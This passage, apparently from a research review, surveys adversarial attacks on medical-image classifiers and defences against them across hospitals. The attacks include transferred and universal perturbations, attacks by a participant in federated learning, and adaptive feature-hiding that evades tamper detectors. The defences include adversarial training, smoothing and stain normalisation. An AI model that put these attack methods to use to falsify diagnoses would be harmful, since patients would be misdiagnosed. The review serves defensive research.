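For retinal images and X-rays, attacks transferred much better when both networks were pre-trained on ImageNet. With matching architectures, the attack reduced the retinal network's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00. When only one of the two retinal networks was pre-trained, transfer was worse than when neither was, so the danger came from shared pre-training. For the lymph-node networks, however, pre-training both weakened transfer.

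Bortsova and colleagues noticed that transfer increased most on the tasks where pre-training had improved diagnosis most. Pre-training raised the AUC without an attack by 0.08 for the retinal network, by 0.03 for the X-ray network and not at all for the lymph-node network. They attribute the pattern to networks that benefit from ImageNet keeping more of what they learned there, which brings their boundaries between classes closer together. Identical starting weights can't be the whole cause, because transfer also increased between networks of different designs, which can't start from the same weights. With only three tasks, though, the link between transfer and the benefit of pre-training could be a coincidence.

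In a further experiment, the target and surrogate models shared pre-training but learned from different patients. The target was trained on a tenth of the first half of the data (about 3,900 retinal photographs, for example) and the surrogate on all of the second half. This setup resembles a small hospital training a public pre-trained network on its own patients' data.

| Both networks' start | Surrogate's design | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
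|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | Same as target | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet | Different | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random | Same as target | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random | Different | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The pre-trained retinal network's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13, although the attacker had no data from its training patients. In this case, sharing pre-trained weights largely cancelled the protection from separate data. The AUCs of networks that started from random weights hardly changed, but the retinal one had an AUC of only 0.61 before the attack, so it had little performance to lose. The lymph-node network is better evidence that such networks can resist the attack, because it worked about as well as its pre-trained counterpart and its AUC fell by no more than 0.03.

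Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to consider private data and less common designs, and to keep details of the design secret, alongside other defences. They acknowledge that giving up pre-training can worsen diagnostic performance. Based on the retinal results, the small hospital's network would perform only slightly better than chance without pre-training.

### A dishonest participant in joint training

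In federated learning, hospitals train one model together without sharing images. A central server sends the current model to each participant, or client. Each client trains it further on its own images and returns the new weights $w_i$, and the server averages them:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i w_i$$

where $p_i$ is usually the client's share of all the training images. The server then sends out the new average $w$ and the process repeats. A dishonest hospital that takes part therefore receives the model the others use, however much its own images differ from theirs.

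In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) simulated such an attack with three clients and a small convolutional network. Each client in turn played the attacker. It took part honestly in 50 rounds of training and then used the shared weights to alter 100 test images with PGD. The researchers measured how often the predicted label changed and averaged the results over the clients.

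| Task | Accuracy without attack | Labels changed, 20 steps | Labels changed, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma (brain MRI) | 84.12% | 27.52% | 32.99% |
| Glioma (brain MRI) | 61.84% | 51.83% | 63.77% |
| Lymph-node cancer (pathology) | 77.01% | 60.98% | 82.27% |

Some of the changed labels could be corrections rather than new errors, because the glioma model was wrong on more than a third of the images before the attack.

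Darzi and colleagues simulated the client hospitals by dividing public collections into chunks and giving each client images from different chunks. They describe the 2,150 pathology patches as randomly distributed among the clients. The attacker also knew the shared weights, which makes this close to a white-box attack. The success rates are therefore poor evidence that an attack still works when the target is a different hospital, but they suggest that an attacking hospital can avoid the problem of mismatched data by joining the training.

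Darzi and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which limits the size of each client's update and adds random noise to stop anyone from working out whether a particular patient's data was used in training. It made the attack less successful against the honest clients than against the attacker's own copy, but they call the effect partial and the method "not very reliable". The noise can also lower the model's accuracy. The limited effect isn't surprising, since differential privacy protects training data and the attack alters images after training.

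Darzi and colleagues argue that adversarial images transfer more easily between hospitals' models when every hospital resizes and normalises its images in the same way, because the data become more alike and the models learn more similar features. They therefore advise hospitals to use varied data and not to enforce one preprocessing pipeline, although this may make the joint model less accurate.

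They didn't test whether varied preprocessing hinders attackers by varying it. Bortsova and colleagues' results support the general idea that attacks transfer less well when the data are less similar, but both halves of their data went through the same preprocessing. The argument is more convincing for an outsider who has to train a surrogate than for a participant in federated learning, who already has the weights and doesn't need similar data to build a similar model. A direct test would train two surrogates on the same patients, one with the target's preprocessing and one with another hospital's, and compare how many altered images transfer. Even if varied preprocessing did hinder attackers, it would add to the site differences that already cause models to fail without an attack.

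### An attacker with the model but no medical images

*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) studies an attacker who has the target's weights but no medical images. The attack uses a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to fool a model when added to almost any image. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images in random order. For each image, it uses the gradient to change the pattern so that the model is more likely to misclassify that image, while keeping the pattern's total size within a limit. Minagi and colleagues used 100,000 everyday photographs for this step instead of images like the target's training data, which attackers would normally use.

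The target networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to classify skin lesions, retinal scans or chest X-rays. The adversarial pattern's magnitude was 4% of an average image's for skin lesions and X-rays, and 8% for retinal scans. On Inception-v3, patterns made from everyday photographs changed about 80% of the skin diagnoses, 40–60% of the retinal ones and 50% of the X-ray ones. Half the X-ray test patients had pneumonia, and the pattern made the network classify most images as normal, so a rate near 50% means that the network missed most of the pneumonia cases.

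An attacker can also try to force a particular diagnosis. Patterns made from ImageNet to produce the label "normal" put 95.7 to 100% of the X-rays in that class, depending on the network's design. With a random pattern of the same size, the networks classified about 55% as normal, which is close to the share of healthy patients. But the method sometimes failed. On a design called VGG16, a pattern made from ImageNet to produce a melanoma diagnosis did so for 10.5% of images, little more than random noise did, whereas a pattern made from medical images reached 97.6%.

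To test how much the shared starting weights mattered, Minagi and colleagues trained Inception-v3 networks from random weights and doubled the size of the patterns.

| Source of the pattern | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| Random noise | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

Patterns from photographs changed fewer skin and X-ray diagnoses than patterns from medical images did, despite being twice as large. For retinal scans they worked just as well, so the weakness doesn't depend entirely on pre-training.

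Keeping its images private therefore gives a hospital little protection if it publishes its model. The experiment didn't test an attacker who has neither the images nor the model. Minagi and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might estimate the model's weights, because training on medical images changes a pre-trained network only slightly, but they didn't test this.

### One pattern against many pathology models

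Pathology foundation models are more useful surrogates for an attacker than models trained on ImageNet, because anyone can download several of them and they already compute features of tissue. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, tested how well a single perturbation pattern transferred between them. The paper is the published version of the 2025 preprint *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* and adds more external datasets and types of model.

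The attack ignores the diagnosis. If $g(x)$ stands for the features a foundation model computes from an image, it looks for the pattern $\delta$ that makes the features of altered images point in a different direction from those of the originals:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos\left(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

Because $\delta$ doesn't depend on any classifier, the attacker doesn't need to know which disease the target detects. During the search, the researchers randomly masked parts of the pattern and dropped some of the model's internal connections from the gradient, so that the pattern would depend less on the quirks of one model. The search needed 900 patches of bowel tissue and took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using all 100,000 patches in the collection did not significantly improve the results.

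A pattern made on the model UNI2-h reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier built on that model's features from 97.37% to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among the nine tissue types. The same pattern lowered accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath, although neither model was used to make it. Random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect. The researchers attacked seven foundation models, but these came from only four developers, and models from the same developer may resemble each other more than independent ones would.

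Wang and colleagues produced the pattern from patches in two archives, then applied it unchanged to tissue from other sources. On six tumour types from the TCGA archive, accuracy fell by between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The pattern also worked on two convolutional networks, although UNI2-h is a transformer. The accuracy of one of these networks, KimiaNet, fell from 87.21% to 57.51% on the TCGA images.

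This experiment comes closest to the case where attacker and target have data from different sites. The attacker's images came from one set of hospitals, and the target's classifier and test images came from others. But the organs and the task also changed, so we can't tell from the results how much the change of site weakened the attack.

Under high contrast, the attack's pattern contains small dark shapes that resemble cell nuclei, and a grid that matches the squares into which a transformer divides an image. Wang and colleagues think the false nuclei work on many models because every pathology model learns to focus on nuclei. That would also explain why the pattern works on images from different hospitals, since nuclei matter in all of those images. The attack doesn't exploit the site signatures in these models' features.

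The attack has practical limits. It can change each pixel by up to 20 grey levels, about eight times as much as in Bortsova and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but the false nuclei make a blinded check by pathologists especially important. They also added the pattern to patches already cut from the slide. An attacker who can change only the slide file would have to work out where the hospital's software will cut it, or find a pattern that works at any position.

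Scrambling the features also doesn't let the attacker choose the diagnosis, and the damage was smaller in a test on whole slides against SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about slides. SlideChat's overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, although its accuracy in predicting oestrogen receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. The researchers made the pattern for this test on the same image model that SlideChat uses, so the test didn't involve transfer to an unknown model.

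### Separate data, shared model

Transformers may also resemble one another more than convolutional networks do. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91.1 to 93.4% of attacks transferred between three transformers, compared with 72.0 to 82.4% between four convolutional networks. If the same held in hospitals, moving to transformers would make attacks by outsiders easier.

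The experiment only weakly supports this. Curl and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights without training them on the medical tasks. They counted every image that a network misclassified after the attack as a success, but a network that has never learned a diagnosis will get most images wrong anyway. That would also explain why the success rate barely changed when they raised the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 32/255. White-box attacks succeeded more often than transferred ones, so the attack did have some effect. But the researchers tested transfer only within each family of networks, and all the networks had the same kind of pre-training.

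A simple model shows how separate data and a shared foundation model could interact. Suppose two hospitals use the same public model $g$ without changing it, and each trains only a last layer on its own patients. The target hospital scores an image as $w \cdot g(x)$, where a positive score means cancer. An attacker at the other hospital knows $g$ and his own layer $w'$, but not $w$. If he can shift the features by a distance $r$ in any direction, he will push directly against $w'$, which lowers the target's score by

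$$r\,\|w\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w'$. Say the target gives a cancer image a score of 2, and $r\|w\|$ is 5. The attack then succeeds whenever $\cos\theta$ exceeds 0.4, so the two layers could be up to 66° apart. If the layers learned mainly the same signs of cancer, they would probably be closer than that. If each learned its own hospital's shortcuts, they could be further apart and the attack could fail. Real features can't be shifted equally far in every direction, so the numbers are only an illustration.

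If each hospital trained its whole network from scratch, the attacker would have to guess $g$ as well. Separate data would then protect the target more, but few hospitals have enough images to train a whole network well. With a shared foundation model, hospitals need fewer images, but the attacker also has most of the target network. How much protection remains is unknown, because Bortsova and colleagues varied the patients and the pre-training within single collections, while Wang and colleagues changed the organ and the task along with the hospital.

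## Defence experiments: training and harmonising for both site change and attack

Developers usually test how well adversarial training works using images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. But a hospital that buys a diagnostic model needs it to resist attacks on its own images, which may look different from the training images.

### Training at four hospitals and testing at a fifth

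Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They used CAMELYON17, a public collection of lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals, where the task is to classify whether a small patch contains tumour. They trained networks on images from four hospitals and tested them on images from the fifth. The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, and adversarial changes were limited to 2/255 per pixel.

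They compared ordinary training with two forms of adversarial training. The first, which they call PGD training, gives equal weight to each original image and its attacked version:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The perturbation $\delta$ comes from five steps of PGD. In Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, the model trains only on the attacked images. Including the original images as well is meant to preserve accuracy on them.

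The second form, TRADES, minimises

$$L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta))$$

The first term rewards the correct diagnosis of the original image. The second penalises any change that an attack causes in the network's output, regardless of the correct diagnosis. If an attacker lowers the predicted probability of tumour from 90% to 55%, the diagnosis is still tumour, but the second term penalises the drop. The weight $\beta$, set to 3 here, controls the size of the penalty.

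| Test | Ordinary training | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals, clean images | 97.48% | 95.31% | 93.59% |
| Training hospitals, under AutoAttack | 0.44% | 83.33% | 85.86% |
| Unseen hospital, clean images | 93.56% | 91.41% | 90.49% |
| Unseen hospital, under AutoAttack | 0.10% | 61.04% | 67.58% |

AutoAttack caused the network trained without adversarial training to misclassify nearly every patch. Adversarial training preserved most correct diagnoses, even at the unseen hospital, but was less effective there. The attack flipped about a third of the PGD-trained network's correct diagnoses at the unseen hospital, compared with an eighth at the training hospitals. For the TRADES-trained network, it flipped about a quarter at the unseen hospital and a twelfth at the training hospitals. A developer who tested only at the training hospitals would overestimate robust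 accuracy at the unseen hospital by 18 to 22 percentage points.

The advantage of TRADES over PGD training at the unseen hospital is uncertain, because results there varied by four or five points between runs. The TRADES network also scored slightly lower under plain PGD (66.31%) than under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

Robustness doesn't always carry over to a new site this well. Alhamoud and colleagues ran the same experiment on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras in several locations. PGD training gave a robust accuracy of 52.85% at the training locations but only 3.96% at a new one. Fixed cameras resemble imaging sites in some ways, so the good result for one unseen hospital may not hold for every hospital.

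### Why it helps with blur but not with a new hospital

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, adversarial training raised accuracy on artificially corrupted MedMNIST tissue slides by about 21 points. But it lowered accuracy on clean images from the unseen CAMELYON17 hospital by two or three points.

Part of the explanation is that the two ordinary networks had different amounts of accuracy to recover. The MedMNIST network lost 64 points under corruption, while the CAMELYON17 network lost only 3.9 points at the unseen hospital. Even a perfect remedy for the change of site could therefore have recovered only 3.9 points on CAMELYON17. PGD training also lowered accuracy on clean images from the training hospitals by 2.2 points.

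PGD training recovered none of the 3.9 points lost between the training hospitals and the unseen one. The lower accuracy at the unseen hospital was therefore probably due to the general effect of adversarial training, which also lowered accuracy at the training hospitals, rather than to additional harm from the change of site. The TRADES network lost 3.1 points, but the difference from 3.9 is well within the variation between runs.

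The type of change probably matters as well. Training on tiny pixel changes teaches a network to rely less on faint, fine patterns, which blur and noise also disturb. But a new stain changes the colour of all the tissue, often by much more than two grey levels. Adversarial training did not narrow the gap between hospitals, which is evidence against Alhamoud and colleagues' suggestion that accuracy held up at the unseen hospital because differences between hospitals resemble pixel perturbations.

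Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested networks on a style they hadn't trained on. When the test images contained moderate random noise, training with noise raised accuracy from 52.74% to 75.05%. On lightly noisy images, networks trained with noise reached 79.60%, about the same as an ordinary network on images without noise (80.24%). The networks' ability to cope with noise carried over to the new style, but the training didn't make the style itself any easier.

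The CAMELYON17 experiment can't show whether adversarial training makes a network rely more or less on site cues. According to the theory, this depends on how strongly the site predicts the diagnosis, which Alhamoud and colleagues didn't vary. Wang and colleagues derived their version of the theory for a simplified procedure that attacks one trained network and trains a second on the altered data, but their synthetic tests showed the same pattern with standard adversarial training.

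Developers could try to cover stain changes by raising the pixel budget, but a 20% heavier stain would need a budget about eight times as large, and even smaller increases can greatly reduce accuracy. When Alhamoud and colleagues doubled the budget on PACS, the TRADES network's accuracy on clean images in an unseen style fell from 72.32% to 50.96%, while the PGD-trained network lost only about four points. They don't report results with a larger budget for CAMELYON17.

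### A guarantee instead of a test

Robust accuracy reflects only the failures that a particular attack finds. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. Alhamoud and colleagues obtained it with randomised smoothing.

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each. They used 100,000.
2. Let the network classify every copy.
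3. Take the most common answer as the diagnosis.
4. Calculate from the size of its lead how large a change would be needed to overturn it.

If the most common answer has a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$, the diagnosis is safe against any change with a total (Euclidean) size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. (Because the vote is a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, here one in a thousand.) With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.32. Spread evenly over a colour patch of 96 by 96 pixels, that is about half a grey level per value.

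Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least a given size. Alhamoud and colleagues report that it fell four times as much at the unseen hospital as in an unseen style on PACS, which they call concerning. The gap was less striking under AutoAttack, where the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy fell by 22 points in pathology and 19 on PACS. Guarantees against rotation barely weakened at the unseen hospital, but this is little evidence about site differences, because tissue patches look similar in any orientation.

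To cover rotation, the researchers varied the angle at random instead of the pixel values. The same idea could cover staining. Suppose software classifies a slide many times and multiplies the amount of dye by a random factor $e^u$ each time, with $u$ drawn evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. For this kind of noise the formula becomes

$$R = \sigma(p_A - p_B)$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.24. An attacker could make the stain up to 27% stronger or 21% weaker without changing the diagnosis. This range would cover an ordinary 20% difference in stain strength, but not a change in the colour of the dyes or the sharpness of the scanner. Alhamoud and colleagues tried smoothing only with pixel noise and geometric changes.

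### Training on brightness fields and stains

Adversarial training can also search over acquisition settings instead of pixels. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, did this with the smooth variations in brightness that an uneven magnetic field causes in MRI. Their network outlines the heart muscle. For each training image $I$, the method searches for the field $\Phi$ that changes the outline most:

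$$\max_c D\left(f_\theta(I),\, f_\theta(I \cdot \Phi(c))\right) \quad \text{with} \quad |\Phi(c) - 1| \le 0.3$$

A grid of sixteen control points $c$ defines the field, which can brighten or darken any pixel by up to 30%. $D$ measures the difference between the two predictions, with extra weight on the outline. The network then learns to reduce that difference. Because the search compares predictions with each other, it also works on unlabelled scans.

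Chen and colleagues trained on 14 healthy people and tested on other healthy people and on patients with four heart conditions. The average Dice score was 0.841 with ordinary random changes to the training images, 0.852 with random brightness fields and 0.868 with adversarial ones. The largest gains, about 0.04 each, were for patients with a dilated heart and patients with an earlier heart attack.

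The experiment tested the network on new diseases, not new hospitals. The researchers had also corrected uneven brightness in all the images beforehand, so the gain probably came from training on difficult examples rather than from coping better with uneven brightness in the test images. They don't report the trained network's accuracy when an attacker applies a brightness field. One way to find out would be to train an X-ray network in the same way and attack it with the brightness fields of Tian and colleagues.

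Hong did test his method, CASA, on a new hospital. CASA trains the network on the worst stain that the PGD search described earlier finds for each patch. He trained networks from random weights on three CAMELYON17 hospitals, used a fourth for validation and tested on the fifth, with five runs per method.

| Training method | Accuracy at the unseen hospital | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
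| Ordinary | 63.9% | ±11.3 |
| Adversarial changes to colour, contrast and sharpness | 56.4% | ±7.1 |
| Small random stain changes | 80.4% | ±6.6 |
| Large random stain changes | 88.4% | ±7.3 |
| Adversarial stain changes (CASA) | 93.9% | ±1.6 |

Large random changes to the stain produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy by 24.5 points. Searching for adversarial stain changes added another 5.5 points and made the results more consistent. Adversarial changes that didn't follow the physics of staining gave no benefit.

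Hong claims that each stain parameter of a new hospital will fall within his limits with at least 95% confidence. The theorem he uses requires independent samples from the population the claim covers. His 1,000 images come from only three hospitals, and a fourth could stain differently from all three. Treating the three hospitals as the sample would make the theorem's margin of error 85 percentage points instead of 4.7, which is too wide for any guarantee. His accuracy results don't depend on this claim.

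He also doesn't report how the trained network performs under attack. He could have measured this with his existing code by running the stain search on test images, with a tighter limit on the amount of dye, and counting the changed diagnoses. CASA would probably do well on this test because it trains against that kind of change, but there is no obvious reason it would resist pixel noise.

### Changing the Fourier phase

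A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitude of each wave is its strength, and its phase determines where the crests fall. Amplitude mainly carries contrast and texture, while phase mainly carries the position of edges. *PhaseAT* keeps the amplitudes $|X|$ of the brightness channel fixed and searches for the most harmful change in phase:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),\, y) \quad \text{with} \quad X' = |X|\, e^{j(\angle X + \delta)}$$

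Here $x'$ is the image rebuilt from the altered waves $X'$. The network trains on equal parts of original and altered images.

The researchers left each CAMELYON17 hospital out of training in turn. Average accuracy at the hospital left out rose from 77.9% with ordinary training to 85.7%. Across four collections of retinal photographs, average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 58.1%.

These gains are hard to explain as the result of training on changes like those between sites. *PhaseAT* links differences between scanners mainly to amplitude, yet training on adversarial amplitude changes left accuracy at 77.9%, compared with 81.9% for random phase changes. Phase changes also move edges, which a different stain doesn't do. They may instead help by stopping the network from memorising details of the training images. The paper doesn't report accuracy under attack, so the method might help at new hospitals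 without making the network any harder to fool.

The benefit also depends on the network's initial weights. With ImageNet pre-training, ordinary training reached 90.69% on average. The phase changes raised this average to only 91.66%, and they lowered accuracy at one hospital from 92.55% to 86.90%. Alhamoud and colleagues' pre-trained network reached 93.56% at its unseen hospital without a defence, about the same as CASA trained from random weights, although the two studies measured accuracy differently. Hong didn't test a pre-trained network, and the 30-point gain may therefore be much smaller for one.

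### Making hospitals look alike

Harmonisation is meant to remove site differences rather than expose the network to more of them. Stain normalisation, its most common form in pathology, estimates the two dye colours in a slide and replaces them with those of a reference slide. *H&E-adversarial network* (Marini, Atzori and colleagues, 2022) compared it with several alternatives.

One of these was domain-adversarial training, the approach Bouaziz and Chebouba took with X-rays. It alters no images. Instead, the network's shared layers learn to defeat a second output that tries to name the site. They do so through gradient reversal. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the shared layers, each update is

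$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{diagnosis}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{site}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the weight on hiding the site. The minus sign inside the brackets pushes the shared layers towards features that help the diagnosis but not the identification of the site. The second output meanwhile keeps learning to recognise the site as well as it can.

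Marini and colleagues point out that one hospital may stain its slides in several ways and two hospitals may stain alike. In their version, the second output predicts the six numbers that describe the dye colours, rather than predicting the hospital. They trained each method ten times and tested it on collections from other sources, five for colon tissue and two for prostate. Their measure, kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement with the pathologists' labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

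| Method | Colon, new sources | Prostate, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.424 | 0.052 |
| Stain normalisation | 0.492 | 0.271 |
| Random colour changes in training | 0.488 | 0.418 |
| Domain-adversarial, hiding the source | 0.497 | 0.390 |
| Domain-adversarial, hiding the dye colours | 0.532 | 0.474 |

Every method helped, especially with prostate tissue, where the uncorrected network performed close to chance. But even the best prostate result was well below the 0.725 the same method reached on its training sources. In Hong's experiment, stain normalisation reached 78.0% and domain-adversarial training 69.8%, compared with 63.9% for ordinary training. The stain normalisation results varied by almost 15 points between runs.

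Neither Marini and colleagues nor Hong tested these methods under attack. Stain normalisation should make an attack that changes only the stain harder. If it worked perfectly, every stain of the same tissue would produce the same normalised image, and an attacker would gain nothing by changing the stain. But it is imperfect, and the hospital's signature survived it in Howard and colleagues' experiments. An adaptive attacker would include the normalisation step in the search and look for stains that it handles badly.

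Normalisation offers less protection against pixel noise and can amplify it. If a slide is pale and the software doubles its optical density to match the reference, a pixel with brightness $I$ becomes $I^2/255$, so 200 becomes 156.9. If an attacker first lowers the pixel by two levels to 198, it becomes 153.7, and the change grows from 2 levels to 3.1. For a dark pixel with a brightness of 100, the same two-level change shrinks to about 1.6 levels.

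Dong and colleagues treat processing trained to undo an attacker's changes as a separate kind of defence. They warn that such processing can also erase signs of disease, which often occupy only a few pixels in a medical image. Stain normalisation isn't trained to undo attacks, so there is little reason to expect it to remove pixel noise.

Domain-adversarial training hides the site in typical images, but an attacker looks for the worst image. It can also leave much of the site's signature in place, as in Bouaziz and Chebouba's X-ray experiment, where a probe could still identify the hospital in 85% of cases. And it can conflict with the diagnosis if a disease is more common at one hospital. Fluid around the lungs is far more common in CheXpert than in PadChest, so even a perfect detector of fluid would reveal something about where an image came from, and the penalty would discourage the network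 from learning to detect fluid.

### Both kinds of change in one training run

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues combined adversarial training with changes that imitate acquisition. Their method, RTDA, makes two versions of each training image: an attacked one, $x+\delta$, and one with simple random alterations, $g(x)$. It minimises

$$L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}\left(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(g(x)),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\right)$$

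The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the three predictions disagree and is zero when they are identical. The network therefore has to diagnose the attacked image correctly and make the same prediction for all three versions.

They compared RTDA with six other training methods on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound, and report that it improved resistance to attack and performance under an artificial shift in contrast. For ultrasound, the shift included low contrast, which can occur when the operator presses the probe too hard. RTDA models had also been trained on such contrast changes, whereas models given plain adversarial training hadn't, so the comparison favoured RTDA. The experiments didn't include images from an unseen hospital.

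The equivalent experiment in pathology would train a network on adversarial stains and adversarial pixel noise together, then attack it on images from an unseen hospital with each separately and with both at once. The combined attack matters because gaining resistance to one kind of change may reduce resistance to the other.

### Choosing the hospitals for the test

Alhamoud and colleagues tested robustness at only one unseen hospital. Chest X-ray results suggest that the choice of hospital can make a large difference. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier studies and found that every one had used a single dataset and only two had examined strong defences.

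They then used PGD with a budget of 1/255 to attack six networks of the same design, five trained on one collection each and one on several combined. None had been adversarially trained. The score was the share of images for which the network's most probable finding, out of 18, was still correct. The network trained on NIH images scored 34.38% on CheXpert images, 13.78% on NIH images and 3.31% on PadChest images, a tenfold difference between the highest and lowest scores.

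The ranking of the networks also changed with the measure. On NIH images, the NIH network came first when only the top finding counted, but the PadChest network overtook it, with 34.94% against 21.41%, when the top three counted. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing collections makes a network less robust, but the mixed network was second worst when only the top finding counted and second best when the top three did.

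They also argue that some errors are more dangerous than others. In another attack, they steered each network towards findings that rarely occur with its original prediction. The NIH network's score fell from 13.78% to between 2.7 and 3.1%, depending on how they set up the attack.

The tables don't give the networks' scores on unaltered images, so a low score could mean either that the attack worked or that the network was already wrong. This matters most for an experiment that few others have attempted, in which the surrogate and the target were trained on different hospitals' X-rays. The NIH network scored between 15.66% and 15.81% on images prepared on five surrogates, compared with 13.78% when the attack used the NIH network itself. The small difference could mean that an attack is almost as effective when the surrogate is trained on another hospital's data. But such similar results from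 five surrogates could also mean that the transferred attacks did almost nothing, and that the network would have scored about 16% without any attack.

Other results suggest the attack wasn't working properly. For three of the six networks, the white-box attack was less effective than every transferred one. The score for the top finding also rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew, although a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect 25 steps were too few to search the larger range.

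A stricter version of Alhamoud and colleagues' experiment would leave out each of the five hospitals in turn and report clean and robust accuracy for each. In *PhaseAT*'s tests with pre-trained networks, clean accuracy after ordinary training already ranged from 82.56% to 94.48%, depending on the hospital left out.

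## Defence experiments: detecting or blocking altered images

Some altered images still fool the network after adversarial training. A hospital can try to catch these before anyone acts on the diagnosis, by looking for traces of tampering in the image or by checking that the file hasn't changed since it left the scanner.

### Detection from a network's features

Most detectors examine the diagnostic network's features instead of the pixels, because a change too faint to see can grow as it passes through the network's layers. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested this on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and close-up images of skin lesions. With perturbations of at most 1/255, PGD cut the accuracy of their three networks from around 90% to less than 1%. The researchers then compared several ways to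 detect the altered images.

One of them, kernel density, measures how crowded an image's neighbourhood is. If $z(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, and $X_k$ for the training images with the same diagnosis $k$, then

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x) - z(x')\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how close another image must be to count. An image surrounded by similar ones gets a high value, and an isolated one gets a value near zero. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance takes in four times as many images, the value is about 2, and if it takes in eight times as many, about 3. The simplest method was to train an ordinary classifier on the features of clean and altered images.

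Kernel density reached an AUC above 99% against every attack, and the feature classifier reached more than 98%. LID was less reliable, with 65% against FGSM on skin images. Feature classifiers trained on only FGSM or only PGD images also detected the other attacks.

Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, explain why this was so easy. Consider a network with two diagnoses, 0 and 1, and an attack that pushes an image from 0 to 1. Let $w_{i0}$ and $w_{i1}$ be the weights that connect feature $z_i$ to the two diagnoses, and $p_1$ the current probability of diagnosis 1. The gradient that guides the attack is

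$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (1 - p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

The first factor is always positive and the weights are fixed, so every step tends to push the feature in the same direction, even after the diagnosis has flipped. If genuine diseased images have values between 2 and 4 for some feature and the attack pushes it to 9, the network becomes very confident in the wrong diagnosis, but the attack can be detected because 9 is well outside the genuine range.

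Ma and colleagues' result is now mainly of historical interest because they designed their attacks only to change the diagnosis, without trying to evade the detector. They also trained and tested each detector on images from the same collection, and the skin test included only 107 original images.

### Attacks designed with the detector in mind

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. The attacker looks for a change to the image that causes a wrong diagnosis without triggering the detector. Yao and colleagues' version steers the image's features in every layer towards the regions occupied by features of genuine images with the target diagnosis. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the hospital uses.

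The tests changed each pixel by at most 1/256. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the average, relative to their normal spread. The table gives each detector's AUC against PGD, with and without the hiding step.

| Detector | Retina, PGD | Retina, with hiding | Chest X-ray, PGD | Chest X-ray, with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4% | 73.4% | 100% | 82.3% |
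| LID | 99.6% | 73.2% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 4.2% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Neural network on features | 100% | 58.6% | 100% | 33.7% |

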